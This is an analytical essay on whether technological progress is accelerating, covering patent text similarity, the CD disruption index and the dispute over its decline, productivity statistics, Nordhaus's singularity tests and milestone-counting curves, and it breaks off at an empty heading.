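Breakthroughs came in three waves: the mid- to late 19th century, the 1920s and 1930s, and the years after 1980. According to Kelly and colleagues, electricity and transport drove the index in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity between the wars, and computers and communication in the latest wave. This pattern is neither a steady acceleration nor a long decline. It is compatible with Gordon's view that life at home has changed less since 1940, because the latest wave is concentrated in the fields he agrees kept advancing.

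A boom in patenting can look like a wave of innovation because the third step adds up similarities instead of averaging them. If patenting grows by 5 percent a year and both windows are five years long, even an average patent has a ratio of later to earlier similarity of about 1.28. Comparing patents only with others from the same year corrects for a boom that affects every field equally, but not for one confined to a single field. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in software patents may make them look more influential than they are.

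### The CD index

The CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, measures whether a paper or patent replaces the work it builds on. If later authors cite it without citing its references, it is disruptive. If they cite both, it is consolidating. The formula is

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1, and researchers usually count citations from the first five years after publication.

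A hypothetical paper, P, cites two older papers, Q1 and Q2. Ten later papers cite at least one of the three. Five cite only P, two cite P and Q1, and three cite Q1 or Q2 but not P. P's disruption score is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3, which makes it mildly disruptive. Small changes to the citation network greatly change the score.

| Network | F | B | R | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
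| The database has lost P's references | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Three of the papers that cited only P also cite Q1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −0.30 |
| Ten more papers cite Q1 but not P | 5 | 2 | 13 | 0.15 |

Some scores look sensible. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, which made earlier models obsolete, scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's paper on their Nobel-winning method for calculating electronic structure, which applied an existing theorem, scores −0.22. But the patent on Google's search algorithm scores only 0.16, barely above the average patent.

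The index does not measure importance. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) notes that three citing papers are enough for a positive score, which is too few to indicate a scientific revolution. R can also outweigh the other terms, as *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) observes, so some researchers leave it out. Without R, P would score 3/7, or 0.43.

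### The dispute over declining disruption

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from six datasets. Their main results cover 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and patents from 1976 to 2010. Average scores fell steeply in every field.

| Field | First average | Average in 2010 | Fall |
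|---|---|---|---|
| Social science papers | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Physical science papers | 0.36 (1945) | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Computer and communications patents | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Drug and medical patents | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 0.35 |

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that missing references produced most of this fall in measured disruptiveness. If a database records no references for a paper, it shows no predecessors for later papers to cite, so a single citation gives the paper a perfect disruptiveness score of 1. The main data contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with that score. A bug in plotting software had hidden them from the published histograms, although they still counted in the averages. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 papers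 and 100 patents that had perfect scores and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

A small share of perfect scores can dominate an average when the other scores are close to zero. Suppose papers without perfect scores average 0.02. If the share of papers with perfect scores falls from 30 percent to 2 percent as databases improve, the overall average falls from 0.31 to 0.04, even though the science has not changed. When Holst and colleagues excluded the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

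*Nature* published the critique in August 2026, nearly three years after it was submitted, under a milder title, in which such artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, told VUB, his university in Brussels, that the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking either.

The original researchers replied in the same journal on the same day. In a longer version, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), they applied the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for works without references, and still found that disruptiveness fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. They also disputed the critics' data. About a fifth of the works they could match in the open database SciSciNet were not research, and the sample included *For Dummies* guides and Dr. Seuss books, which cite nothing. Of the critics'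 100 sampled papers, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, the main source for the 2023 study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

These numbers support part of each side's case. Adjustment removes most of the fall for papers, leaving about a sixth of the raw fall in the social sciences and a quarter in the physical sciences. For patents, roughly half remains. With over 22 million papers, almost any difference would be statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance. Park and colleagues point out that a decline of 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). That comparison makes the decline sound large, but the gap is small on a scale that runs from −1 to 1, so the index does a poor job of separating Nobel-winning work from the rest.

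Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper made and received, and the decline still appeared. Park and colleagues replied that shuffling effectively preserves R, and that without R the scores decline in the real network but stay flat in the shuffled one. The flat scores are weak support for their reply, because papers that cite P in a shuffled network almost never cite its references too, which keeps the score close to 1 in any year.

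*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) points to a possible artefact other than missing references. It argues that scores fall simply because researchers publish more, which leaves more papers to cite any paper's predecessors. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that, after correcting for this, Petersen and colleagues think disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Wu and colleagues object that the study covers only 1995 to 2015, after the steepest part of the decline.

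The wider literature leans towards a real decline. Most of the studies in Wu and colleagues' inventory report one, and some use no citations. Bowen and colleagues, for instance, analysed the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. But all three of the 2023 researchers helped compile the inventory, and about twenty of its studies use the same database, so the studies overlap more than their number suggests. Studies of cars and mobile phones avoid citations but may have a similar flaw, because the first products in a dataset have no predecessors in it and will look new. The inventory also lists Boot and Vladimirov's result as evidence of decline, although the disclosure law may have changed what firms patented rather than what they invented.

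Two of the main measures for patents moved in opposite directions after 1980. The number of breakthroughs surged by Kelly and colleagues' text measure, while CD scores fell. A boom in patenting could produce both trends. More later patents would resemble each patent, which would raise its text score, and more would cite its predecessors without citing it, which would lower its CD score.

Even if average disruptiveness has really fallen, the number of breakthroughs may not have. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total grew enormously. Breakthroughs therefore made up a shrinking share of the output, as one would expect if research productivity is falling.

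### AI as an author

A paper from 2025 will not have a five-year CD score until 2030, so nobody can yet observe the full effect of AI-written papers on the index. The effects below are predictions based on how the measures work.

Raw counts are the most vulnerable to gaming, because people inflate them whenever they matter. *Assessing Innovation Measurement* (National Academies, 2017) describes a workshop where Ben Martin recalled that British universities created 70 spin-off companies a year until the science minister began talking about the number. The next year they created 200. With AI, producing a paper or patent application takes far less work than founding a company, so paper and patent counts are probably even easier to inflate.

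AI would probably lower CD scores. If it helps people write more papers, most of them will cite familiar work and ignore any particular recent paper. In the invented network, ten such papers halved P's score. AI also makes it easy to add references, and *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) cites an argument by Huang and Xie that scores fall mechanically as reference lists grow. Fabricated references would raise scores, because a database cannot link them to real papers, so a paper with no genuine references could get a perfect score.

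Studies of AI as a research subject cannot settle the matter. Wu and colleagues list one study that found AI papers became more disruptive after 2014 and another that found AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020. However, the patents in the second study predate the chatbots that can draft a patent.

The text measure could falsely identify patents as breakthroughs. AI models use some words and phrases unusually often, and the first patents to contain them will differ from the human-written patents before them and resemble the AI-written ones that follow. Kelly and colleagues treat this pattern as the sign of a breakthrough. Their weighting would amplify the error, because a stock phrase that was rare before AI would count as heavily as "alternating current" did in 1888.

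## Productivity, research effort and Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Productivity statistics measure how much an economy produces with the workers and machines it has. An invention affects them only once it helps somebody make something that people pay for, whereas a patent or paper counts as a new idea even if nobody ever uses it.

### Total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It rises when technology improves, and also when employers simply give workers more of the same equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to separate the two. The usual starting point is a production function:

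Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is capital (buildings, machines, software), L is hours worked, and α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. A is TFP. In growth rates, the equation becomes

growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent and hours by 1 percent, and a third of income goes to capital. The inputs account for 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 percentage points of output growth, which leaves 1 percentage point for TFP. Labour productivity rises by 2 percent, half of it from extra capital per hour. If capital's share were 40 percent, the same growth in output and inputs would imply TFP growth of 0.8 percent, a fifth lower.

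Because TFP is a remainder, it includes every error in measuring the inputs. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it "the measure of our ignorance". BBVA OpenMind's *Measuring Productivity in the Context of Technological Change* gives management as an example. Well-run firms produce more with the same staff and equipment, and this counts as TFP because no one measures management as an input. If statisticians could measure it, measured TFP would shrink without any change in the factories. TFP also falls in recessions, when firms keep machines and staff they aren't fully using, even though they still know how to make the same things.

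Other improvements barely show up in GDP. Cheap aspirin taken daily to prevent heart disease could extend many lives while adding almost nothing to output. A switch to clean electricity would be a major technical achievement, but GDP does not count the climate damage it would avoid.

### The American record

Robert Gordon's comparison of American homes suggested a slowdown after 1940. He also compiled the productivity figures for *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*.

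| Period | Growth of output per hour (% a year) | Growth of TFP (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1920 | 1.8 (from 1870) | 0.5 (from 1890) |
| 1920–1970 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

TFP growth revived briefly during the last period, rising from about 0.6 percent a year until 1994 to 1.0 percent in the decade to 2004, then falling to 0.4 percent in the decade after that. Gordon argues that electricity, the combustion engine and running water transformed nearly everything people did, and that a country can make each of those changes only once. In his view, computers transformed a narrower part of life, and most of their effect on business came in the decade to 2004. He also expected an ageing population, weaker gains in education, inequality and public debt to hold back living standards, and forecast that output per hour would grow by only 1.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2040.

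So far the forecast has been too low. After revisions in early 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour had grown 2.2 percent a year since the current business cycle began at the end of 2019. The annual average for 2025 was also 2.2 percent higher than for 2024, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, which reprinted the bureau's figures. Before the revisions, Batten estimated in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that growth had been faster since the start of 2023, at 2.7 percent a year.

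These rates are well above the average since 1970 but below the average for 1920 to 1970. The bureau's much higher figure of 5.2 percent for the third quarter of 2025 is an annualised rate, and output per hour rose by about 1.3 percent in those three months. All of these figures measure labour productivity, so some of the gain could come from companies giving their workers more capital, which TFP would exclude.

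### The price of light

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so an error in the index becomes an error in measured productivity. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, William Nordhaus's 1996 history of lighting, showed how large such errors can be.

People buy candles, lamp oil and electricity to get light, so Nordhaus calculated the price of 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly the light a 100-watt bulb gives off in three-quarters of an hour. In 1800 an ordinary worker had to work more than five hours to buy that much light from candles. In 1992, with a compact fluorescent bulb, it took less than half a second of work. Part of the change came from higher wages, but the price in money also fell, from about 40 cents to an eighth of a cent.

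A conventional index would have shown the price of lighting rising three- to fivefold over the same period. Such an index follows the price of candles and then the price of electricity, but it misses most of the saving when people switch from one to the other. Nordhaus calculated that the index overstated the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600. The lower figure corresponds to an error of only about 3.6 percentage points a year, compounded over 192 years.

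Suppose spending on light grows by 3 percent in a year and the price index rises by 1 percent. The official growth of lighting is then 2 percent. But if the true price fell by 2.6 percent, real growth was nearly 6 percent. The calculation is limited because, as BBVA OpenMind points out, Nordhaus measured what it cost to supply light rather than how much people valued each new source.

Errors like this certainly still affect some price indices. The official index for British telecommunications showed no fall in prices over five years, but a modest correction for better service gives a fall of more than a third. Many people in Silicon Valley believe that such errors hide a productivity boom today, but the errors can explain a slowdown only if they have become larger. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf corrected US figures for several biases and concluded that measurement was no worse than it used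 to be. Counting free online services as payment for watching advertisements would have added about a tenth of a percentage point to yearly US growth between 1995 and 2014.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked at industries that use computers for signs of a boom that official statistics had missed. If statisticians underestimated how much an airline's computers had improved, they would also underestimate its inputs, and the airline's measured TFP would rise quickly. TFP in computer and electronics manufacturing grew by 7.6 percent a year between 1987 and 2014. Air transport was the next fastest industry, at 2.7 percent. There was no general acceleration outside computing.

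Consumer purchases of information technology, about 2.5 percent of GDP, could still hide some productivity growth, because the error wouldn't show up in the productivity of a later industry. Nordhaus supposes that statisticians underestimate productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, and he puts the effect on the whole economy at 0.025 points. But 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25 points. That is too little to hide a boom, though it is about a fifth of the fall in TFP growth after 1970.

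### The delay before output responds

Even perfect price indices would register an invention late. Steam-age factories had several floors, arranged around the drive shafts that carried power from the engine. Replacing the engine with an electric motor helped only a little. The large gains came when companies built low factories around assembly lines and learned to manage them, which took about fifty years, according to the economic historian Paul David. For computers, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that reorganising a business took about a decade and cost many times more than the equipment.

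Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes five of them off production to redesign its processes around AI. Output falls by 5 percent while hours stay the same. Statisticians do not record the redesign as an investment, so measured productivity falls. If output is 10 percent higher once the work is finished, the whole gain appears as TFP, although part of it is a return on the earlier investment.

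Inventions can take decades to raise productivity, so it is hard to tell which period's inventions a productivity figure reflects. The great inventions Gordon describes date mostly from the late 19th century, but the fastest growth came after 1920. Low TFP growth in the 2010s is therefore reasonable evidence that the technologies of the 1980s and 1990s had a limited effect, but much weaker evidence about invention in the 2010s.

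### Research productivity

Growth figures also leave out how much research effort produced the growth. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology, or of TFP, divided by the number of effective researchers. They count effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so better-paid or better-equipped teams count for more.

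The best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort by the end. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7 percent a year. For the US economy as a whole, effective research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has declined, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

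Growth economists describe this with an equation for the production of ideas, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes from the economist Charles Jones:

growth of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the level of technology, E is research effort, and θ is a constant. If β is positive, each further improvement is harder to find. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers at the same time helps, given that some will duplicate each other's work.

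The equation gives a rough idea of what would have happened to chips without the extra researchers. If doubling the researchers doubles the rate of discovery (λ = 1), the figures for Moore's law imply a β of about 0.19. With research effort held at its 1971 level, the transistor count would have grown about 1,200-fold by 2014, instead of about 3 million-fold. A straight line on a logarithmic plot can therefore reflect effort that grows steadily while progress gets steadily harder, and the line would bend downwards if the effort stopped growing.

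For growth to stay constant, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Technology then grows at *r* times the rate of effort, where *r* = λ/β is the return to research effort. Based on Bloom and colleagues' figures, *r* is about 0.32 for the US economy, so if effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 1.3 percent. Each time technology doubles, keeping the same pace requires nearly nine times as much effort (2^(1/0.32)). Epoch AI's estimate of *r* is lower, at 0.25, which raises the requirement to 16 times.

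Acceleration requires research effort to grow faster and faster, which could happen if technology did the research. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort would be proportional to A, and the equation would become growth of A = constant × A^(λ − β). When *r* is above 1, growth speeds up and A becomes infinite in finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. When *r* is below 1, growth slows down even though the AI researchers keep improving.

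Ideas can therefore be getting harder to find in both cases, and the outcome depends on how much harder each advance makes the next one. Research productivity for Moore's law has fallen sharply, but its *r* is about 5 because the research produced so much growth. The value of *r* also depends on the scale, and measuring chips by the square root of the transistor count would halve it. The threshold of 1 has its special meaning only when A is the quantity that multiplies research effort, such as the number of AI researchers that a given computer can run.

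Epoch AI's best data on software come from the chess program Stockfish, where *r* is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for four other kinds of software are above 1, but each is based on a single average rate of progress, and none is significantly different from 1. Software researchers also need computers for experiments, which the simple model leaves out. I would not draw a conclusion in either direction from these numbers.

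### Nordhaus's model of a singularity

Nordhaus's model produces runaway growth without assuming that research speeds up. Technology improves at a constant rate, and growth accelerates because companies can easily replace workers with computers.

The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, between capital and labour. If capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, companies use about σ percent more capital per worker. When σ is below 1, capital's share of their spending falls as it gets cheaper, because extra capital is of little use without more workers. When σ is above 1, companies switch to capital so readily that its share rises.

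In the model, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share is proportional to

(AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

AK is effective capital, the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. Suppose capital's share of income starts at 40 percent and effective capital per worker grows at a continuous rate of 13 percent a year, with 10 percentage points from better technology and 3 from investment. After 70 years, effective capital per worker is about 9,000 times its starting level.

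| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share after 70 years |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.1 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 80% |

With a constant number of workers, output growth equals capital's share of income times the growth rate of effective capital. At the start this is 0.4 × 13, or 5.2 percent a year. As capital's share rises, the same improvement in computers adds more to output. Owners invest part of that output in more computers, so the capital stock also grows faster than the table assumes. Once capital receives 80 percent of income and its quantity is growing by 15 percent a year, output grows by 0.8 × (10 + 15), or 20 percent a year.

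Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and technology that improved by 10 percent a year. Growth exceeded the upper limit of the chart after about 70 years. Wages were growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, while workers' share of income shrank towards zero.

Once capital receives nearly all the income, output is proportional to AK. A fixed fraction of output becomes new capital, and A grows at a rate *h*, so capital grows at a rate proportional to e^(ht). If *h* is 10 percent a year, that rate doubles every seven years. The growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date, so Nordhaus's singularity is a sharp and lasting break in the pace of growth rather than a mathematical singularity. For practical purposes, he dates it to the year when growth passes 20 percent.

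Consumers could cause a milder acceleration by spending a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest. The economist William Baumol expected spending to shift instead towards services such as haircuts and live music, whose productivity hardly rises. Nordhaus checked up to 90 categories of American consumption back to 1929 and found a small effect: shifts in spending slowed growth, as Baumol expected, by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

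### The six tests

The model predicts how several economic statistics should behave as the economy approaches a singularity. Nordhaus's first version, in 2015, had six such tests. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises them. The table adds US figures where the 2017 revision includes them.

| Indicator | Prediction | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
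| Productivity growth | Rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, slow |
| Price of capital goods | Falls rapidly | Falling slowly, except for computers | Negative |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–1990, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
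| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | 4.6% in 1960, 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, slow |
| Growth of real wages | Rises | 2.3% a year in 1960–1990, 2.6% in 1990–2000 and 1.5% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results to 80 percent, the level at which growth passes 20 percent in the simulation. If the trend since 2000 continued, capital's share of income would reach that level around 2100. At the slower trend since 1990, about 0.2 percentage points a year, the remaining 40 points would take two centuries.

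The projected date for information capital depends even more on the method. Its share grew by 1.5 percent a year between 1960 and 2012, and at that rate it would reach 80 percent in about 137 years. If it instead kept rising by about 0.1 percentage points a year, its average gain over the same period, it would take more than 650 years. Both estimates support Nordhaus's conclusion that this is over a century away, but they are too far apart for a precise date to mean much.

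The 2017 revision still had six tests, but Nordhaus replaced those on capital prices and wages with tests of the elasticity of substitution and of hidden productivity outside computing. The hidden productivity test was negative. The elasticity test was ambiguous because the estimate depends on whether technology favoured capital and labour equally, which can't be checked from the data. For 1965 to 2014, Nordhaus got an elasticity of 1.19 assuming that it did, and 0.83 assuming that it steadily favoured one of them. An elasticity of 1.19 would eventually lead to a singularity, and 0.83 would lead to stagnation.

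According to Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the version of the paper that Nordhaus published in 2021 had seven tests, of which five were negative and two were positive but slow. The conclusion hardly changed across versions, which isn't surprising, since the main series changed little and the additions gave no support to a singularity. The tests are also not independent, because productivity, wages and capital's share all depend on the same two quantities in the model, the elasticity and the growth of effective capital. Five failures are therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than they would be if they came from separate experiments.

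The capital tests also rely on official price indices. If statisticians miss some of the improvement in computers, they understate both the fall in capital prices and the growth of the capital stock. An analyst of the 19th century who used a conventional index for lighting would have concluded that light was getting more expensive.

### How much warning would the tests give?

The economist Robin Hanson treated the 2015 version as a refutation. In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson noted that the data contradicted four of the six predictions, not counting the best estimates of the elasticity, which were below 1. Hanson added that many other economic models of a singularity were possible, and asked whether anyone had a simple one that fitted the data better.

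One candidate divides work into tasks. In Davidson's example, making a cheese sandwich takes bread, cheese and someone to put them together. If machines make the bread and cheese at almost no cost, the number of sandwiches still depends on how fast people can assemble them. The automated steps become a smaller share of the cost, just as farming shrank as a share of the economy once machines did most of the work. When the last step is automated, the limit disappears. In a similar example from Nordhaus, going from two pilots to one doubles productivity per pilot, and going from one to none makes it infinite.

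If automation works like this, most of Nordhaus's indicators could stay flat until it is nearly complete. An economist would measure an elasticity below 1 for as long as people did some essential task, and would wrongly take it as evidence that computers could never replace them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) formalises this idea. In its model, tasks complement one another, so capital and labour do too at any given moment. But within each task a machine can fully replace a person, and this substitution eventually dominates as machines learn from accumulating data. Output then becomes infinite in finite time, without the elasticity above 1 that Nordhaus needed.

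By contrast, if Nordhaus's own model is right, capital's share rises noticeably well before the singularity. On the assumptions behind the table of elasticities, with an elasticity of 1.25, the share rises by 6 percentage points in the first ten years and 4 in the last ten. The test is therefore good at detecting the singularity Nordhaus described but poor at detecting one that comes from automating tasks.

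Davidson concluded that the tests lowered the probability of explosive growth (over 30 percent a year) before 2040, but gave little evidence about the second half of the century. Davidson expected these statistics to give more warning than GDP, but less than data on machine learning itself. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, one commenter compared AI with nuclear fission, arguing that nobody in 1880 could have predicted the atomic bomb from the yearly growth of dynamite production. Another replied that the bomb depended on a quirk of physics, whereas AI researchers build on one another's work step by step. The first commenter answered that the relevant similarity was self-amplification, since a nuclear pile shows no gain until it holds enough fissile material.

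I find the analogy useful only for illustrating that a self-amplifying process can have a threshold, and that a trend measured below the threshold may not reveal where it is. It doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. Researchers studying the same economics disagree widely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Nordhaus's estimate of a century or more alongside an analysis by Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave even odds of explosive growth by 2100.

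### The indicators by 2026

Productivity growth has moved furthest in the direction that Nordhaus's model predicts. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since 2019, faster than the earlier rates, which Gordon expected to persist or fall. It also grew quickly for about a decade after the mid-1990s and then slowed, so the recent increase could be temporary too.

Real wage growth has not risen sharply. In the last quarter of 2025, output per hour was 2.8 percent higher than a year earlier, and Used Car News reports a 1.3 percent rise in unit labour costs, the amount employers pay for each unit of output. These figures imply that hourly pay rose by about 4.1 percent. Prices rose by 2 to 3 percent, so real pay grew by about 1 to 2 percent, close to the 1.5 percent Nordhaus found for 2000 to 2013.

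The same figures point to a rise in capital's share. When pay per unit of output grows more slowly than its price, workers receive a smaller part of the output's value. Labour's share probably fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point in 2025, faster than the trend Nordhaus extrapolated to 2100, though this is only one year. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also repeats the economist Matthew Rognlie's caution that much of the earlier rise in capital's share came from housing and higher company mark-ups, neither of which has much to do with computers replacing people.

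The elasticity of substitution remains uncertain. A 2020 study cited in Chilarescu's *A production function with variable elasticity of substitution greater than one* (2021) estimates it at between 0.45 and 0.87 for the whole economy, while other work finds values above 1 in richer countries. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* still describes the question as contested and raises the possibility that no stable value exists.

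Nordhaus's other indicators respond slowly by construction. Companies have spent heavily on data centres since 2023, but each year's investment adds to a capital stock that includes every house, office and factory in the country. If information capital's share of that stock had grown by 5 percent a year from 2012, more than three times its earlier rate, it would be only about 20 percent in 2026. The ratio of capital to output changes slowly for the same reason. Capital prices have a different problem, because AI models of a given ability need less computing power to run each year. An index that follows the price of a server will miss most of that saving, as the old indices missed the falling price of light.

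The post that opened the LessWrong discussion suggested a more direct test of whether new companies can grow rapidly just by obtaining a lot of computing power. The revenue of the three leading AI companies, which Epoch AI's forecasters badly underestimated, is closer to that test than anything in Nordhaus's tables. But at the end of 2025 that revenue was only about a thousandth of US GDP, and Davidson warns that many small sectors grow quickly for a time without ever affecting overall economic growth.

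## Counting milestones in history

Nordhaus's tests use about a century of economic statistics. Other writers have looked for acceleration over much longer periods, using the major turning points in human history or even in the history of the universe. They date these turning points, measure the gaps between them, and extend the pattern of shrinking gaps into the future.

In *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983), the astronomer Gerald Hawkins counted five "mindsteps", new ways of seeing the world that came with inventions such as pictures, writing, mathematics, printing and the computer. He forecast the next one for 2021, with others in 2045 and 2051. The gaps between these dates are 24 and 6 years, so the second is a quarter as long as the first. If each later gap shrinks by the same ratio, the gaps after 2021 add up to 24 + 6 + 1.5 + ... = 32 years, and the series ends in 2053. Extending the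 pattern backwards gives earlier mindsteps in about 1925, 1541 and AD 5.

### How a hyperbola reaches an end date

When gaps shrink by a constant factor, the number of milestones per year follows a hyperbola:

rate = C/(t* − t)

Here t* is the end date and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1 and t* is 2027. Milestones then arrive at a rate of one per 1,000 years in 1027, one per 100 years in 1927 and one per 10 years in 2017. The 900 years from 1027 to 1927, the 90 years from 1927 to 2017 and the nine years from 2017 to 2026 each contain 2.3 milestones (ln 10). Each further tenfold reduction in the remaining time adds another 2.3, so infinitely many milestones fit in before 2027. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, which an exponential rate never produces. Anyone who fits a hyperbola therefore assumes that there is an end date before using the data to estimate it.

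### One set of data, several curves

Much of the argument concerns data that the physicist Theodore Modis compiled in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He merged 302 dates from 13 lists of major events into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. One list was his own, and the sources for the others included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer.

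Modis wanted to measure complexity, which has no agreed unit. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, then assumed that all milestones were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore inversely proportional to the gap that follows it, so a milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds 20 times as much complexity as one followed by a 1,000-year gap. Under these assumptions, the complexity values contain no information beyond the milestones' dates.

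Kurzweil used the same data in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) for a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots the gap after each event against the event's age on logarithmic axes, and the points fall close to a straight line. The historian Andrey Korotayev later fitted hyperbolas to Kurzweil's series and to a separate one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov.

| Version | Data | Curve | Predicted dates |
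|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins | Five mindsteps | Each gap a quarter of the last | 2021, 2045, 2051; end in 2053 |
| Modis, first fit | 28 milestones from 13 lists | Exponential in milestone number | 2008, 2015, 2018; end in about 2020 |
| Modis, preferred fit | The same | S-curve in milestone number | 2038, 2083, 2152 |
| Kurzweil | 15 lists, mostly Modis's | Straight line on logarithmic axes | Singularity in 2045, a date that rests on computing power |
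| Panov and Korotayev | Events from the origin of life to the information revolution | Hyperbola | End in about 2027 |

The hyperbola that Korotayev fits to Kurzweil's series goes to infinity in about 2029. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Korotayev thinks this date more likely marks an inflection, after which the pace of change will slow for a long time, and does not expect progress to accelerate without limit.

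### Why Modis chose the S-curve

In Modis's exponential fit, each gap between milestones is 2.13 times shorter than the last. The first four gaps after the internet are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and all the gaps after it add up to 25.3 years. The curve is exponential only when the horizontal axis counts milestones; plotted against calendar time, it is a hyperbola with an end date, like Korotayev's. The S-curve fit instead gives gaps of 38, 45, 69 and 124 years and puts the fastest change at about 1990.

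The two curves are nearly the same for most of history. Five milestones before the S-curve's midpoint they differ by 4 percent, but one milestone before it they differ by a factor of two. The choice between them therefore depends on the last three or so gaps between milestones, where there is the least evidence. Of the other twelve lists, only Sagan's covered the 20th century, which is partly why Modis added his own. When a milestone had only one date, he could not calculate an error from the spread of dates, so he gave it the average error.

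The S-curve and the exponential both passed the usual test of fit, with confidence levels of 70 and 30 percent respectively. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, conceded that the uncertainties were too large for anyone to take the fits seriously. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise treats the data as compatible with either half an S-curve or the approach to a singularity.

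Modis favors an S-curve mainly because of a general belief about growth. He argues that a population in nature grows in proportion both to its present size and to the room it has left, which produces an S-curve, and that anything that looks exponential is the early part of one. He also considers continued exponential growth absurd, since within 25 years it would put turning points as large as the discovery of DNA five days apart.

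This is a good argument that the gaps cannot shrink forever, but it doesn't establish when they will stop shrinking. Estimating the ceiling of an S-curve from its early part is hard, as Modis's own record shows. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) repeated an earlier forecast that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population. Internet use later passed 90 percent.

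Modis's newest list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), has 14 milestones in human history, from the taming of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. A bell-shaped curve that peaks at about the present fits them well and puts the next cluster of inventions around 2050. But the last four gaps are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no gap is longer than the one before it, so the falling half of the curve is entirely extrapolated. The date for AI is also debatable, since the same milestone includes big data and social media. If Modis had dated it to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would be 17 years and the slowdown would be much harder to see.

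### Dates that have passed

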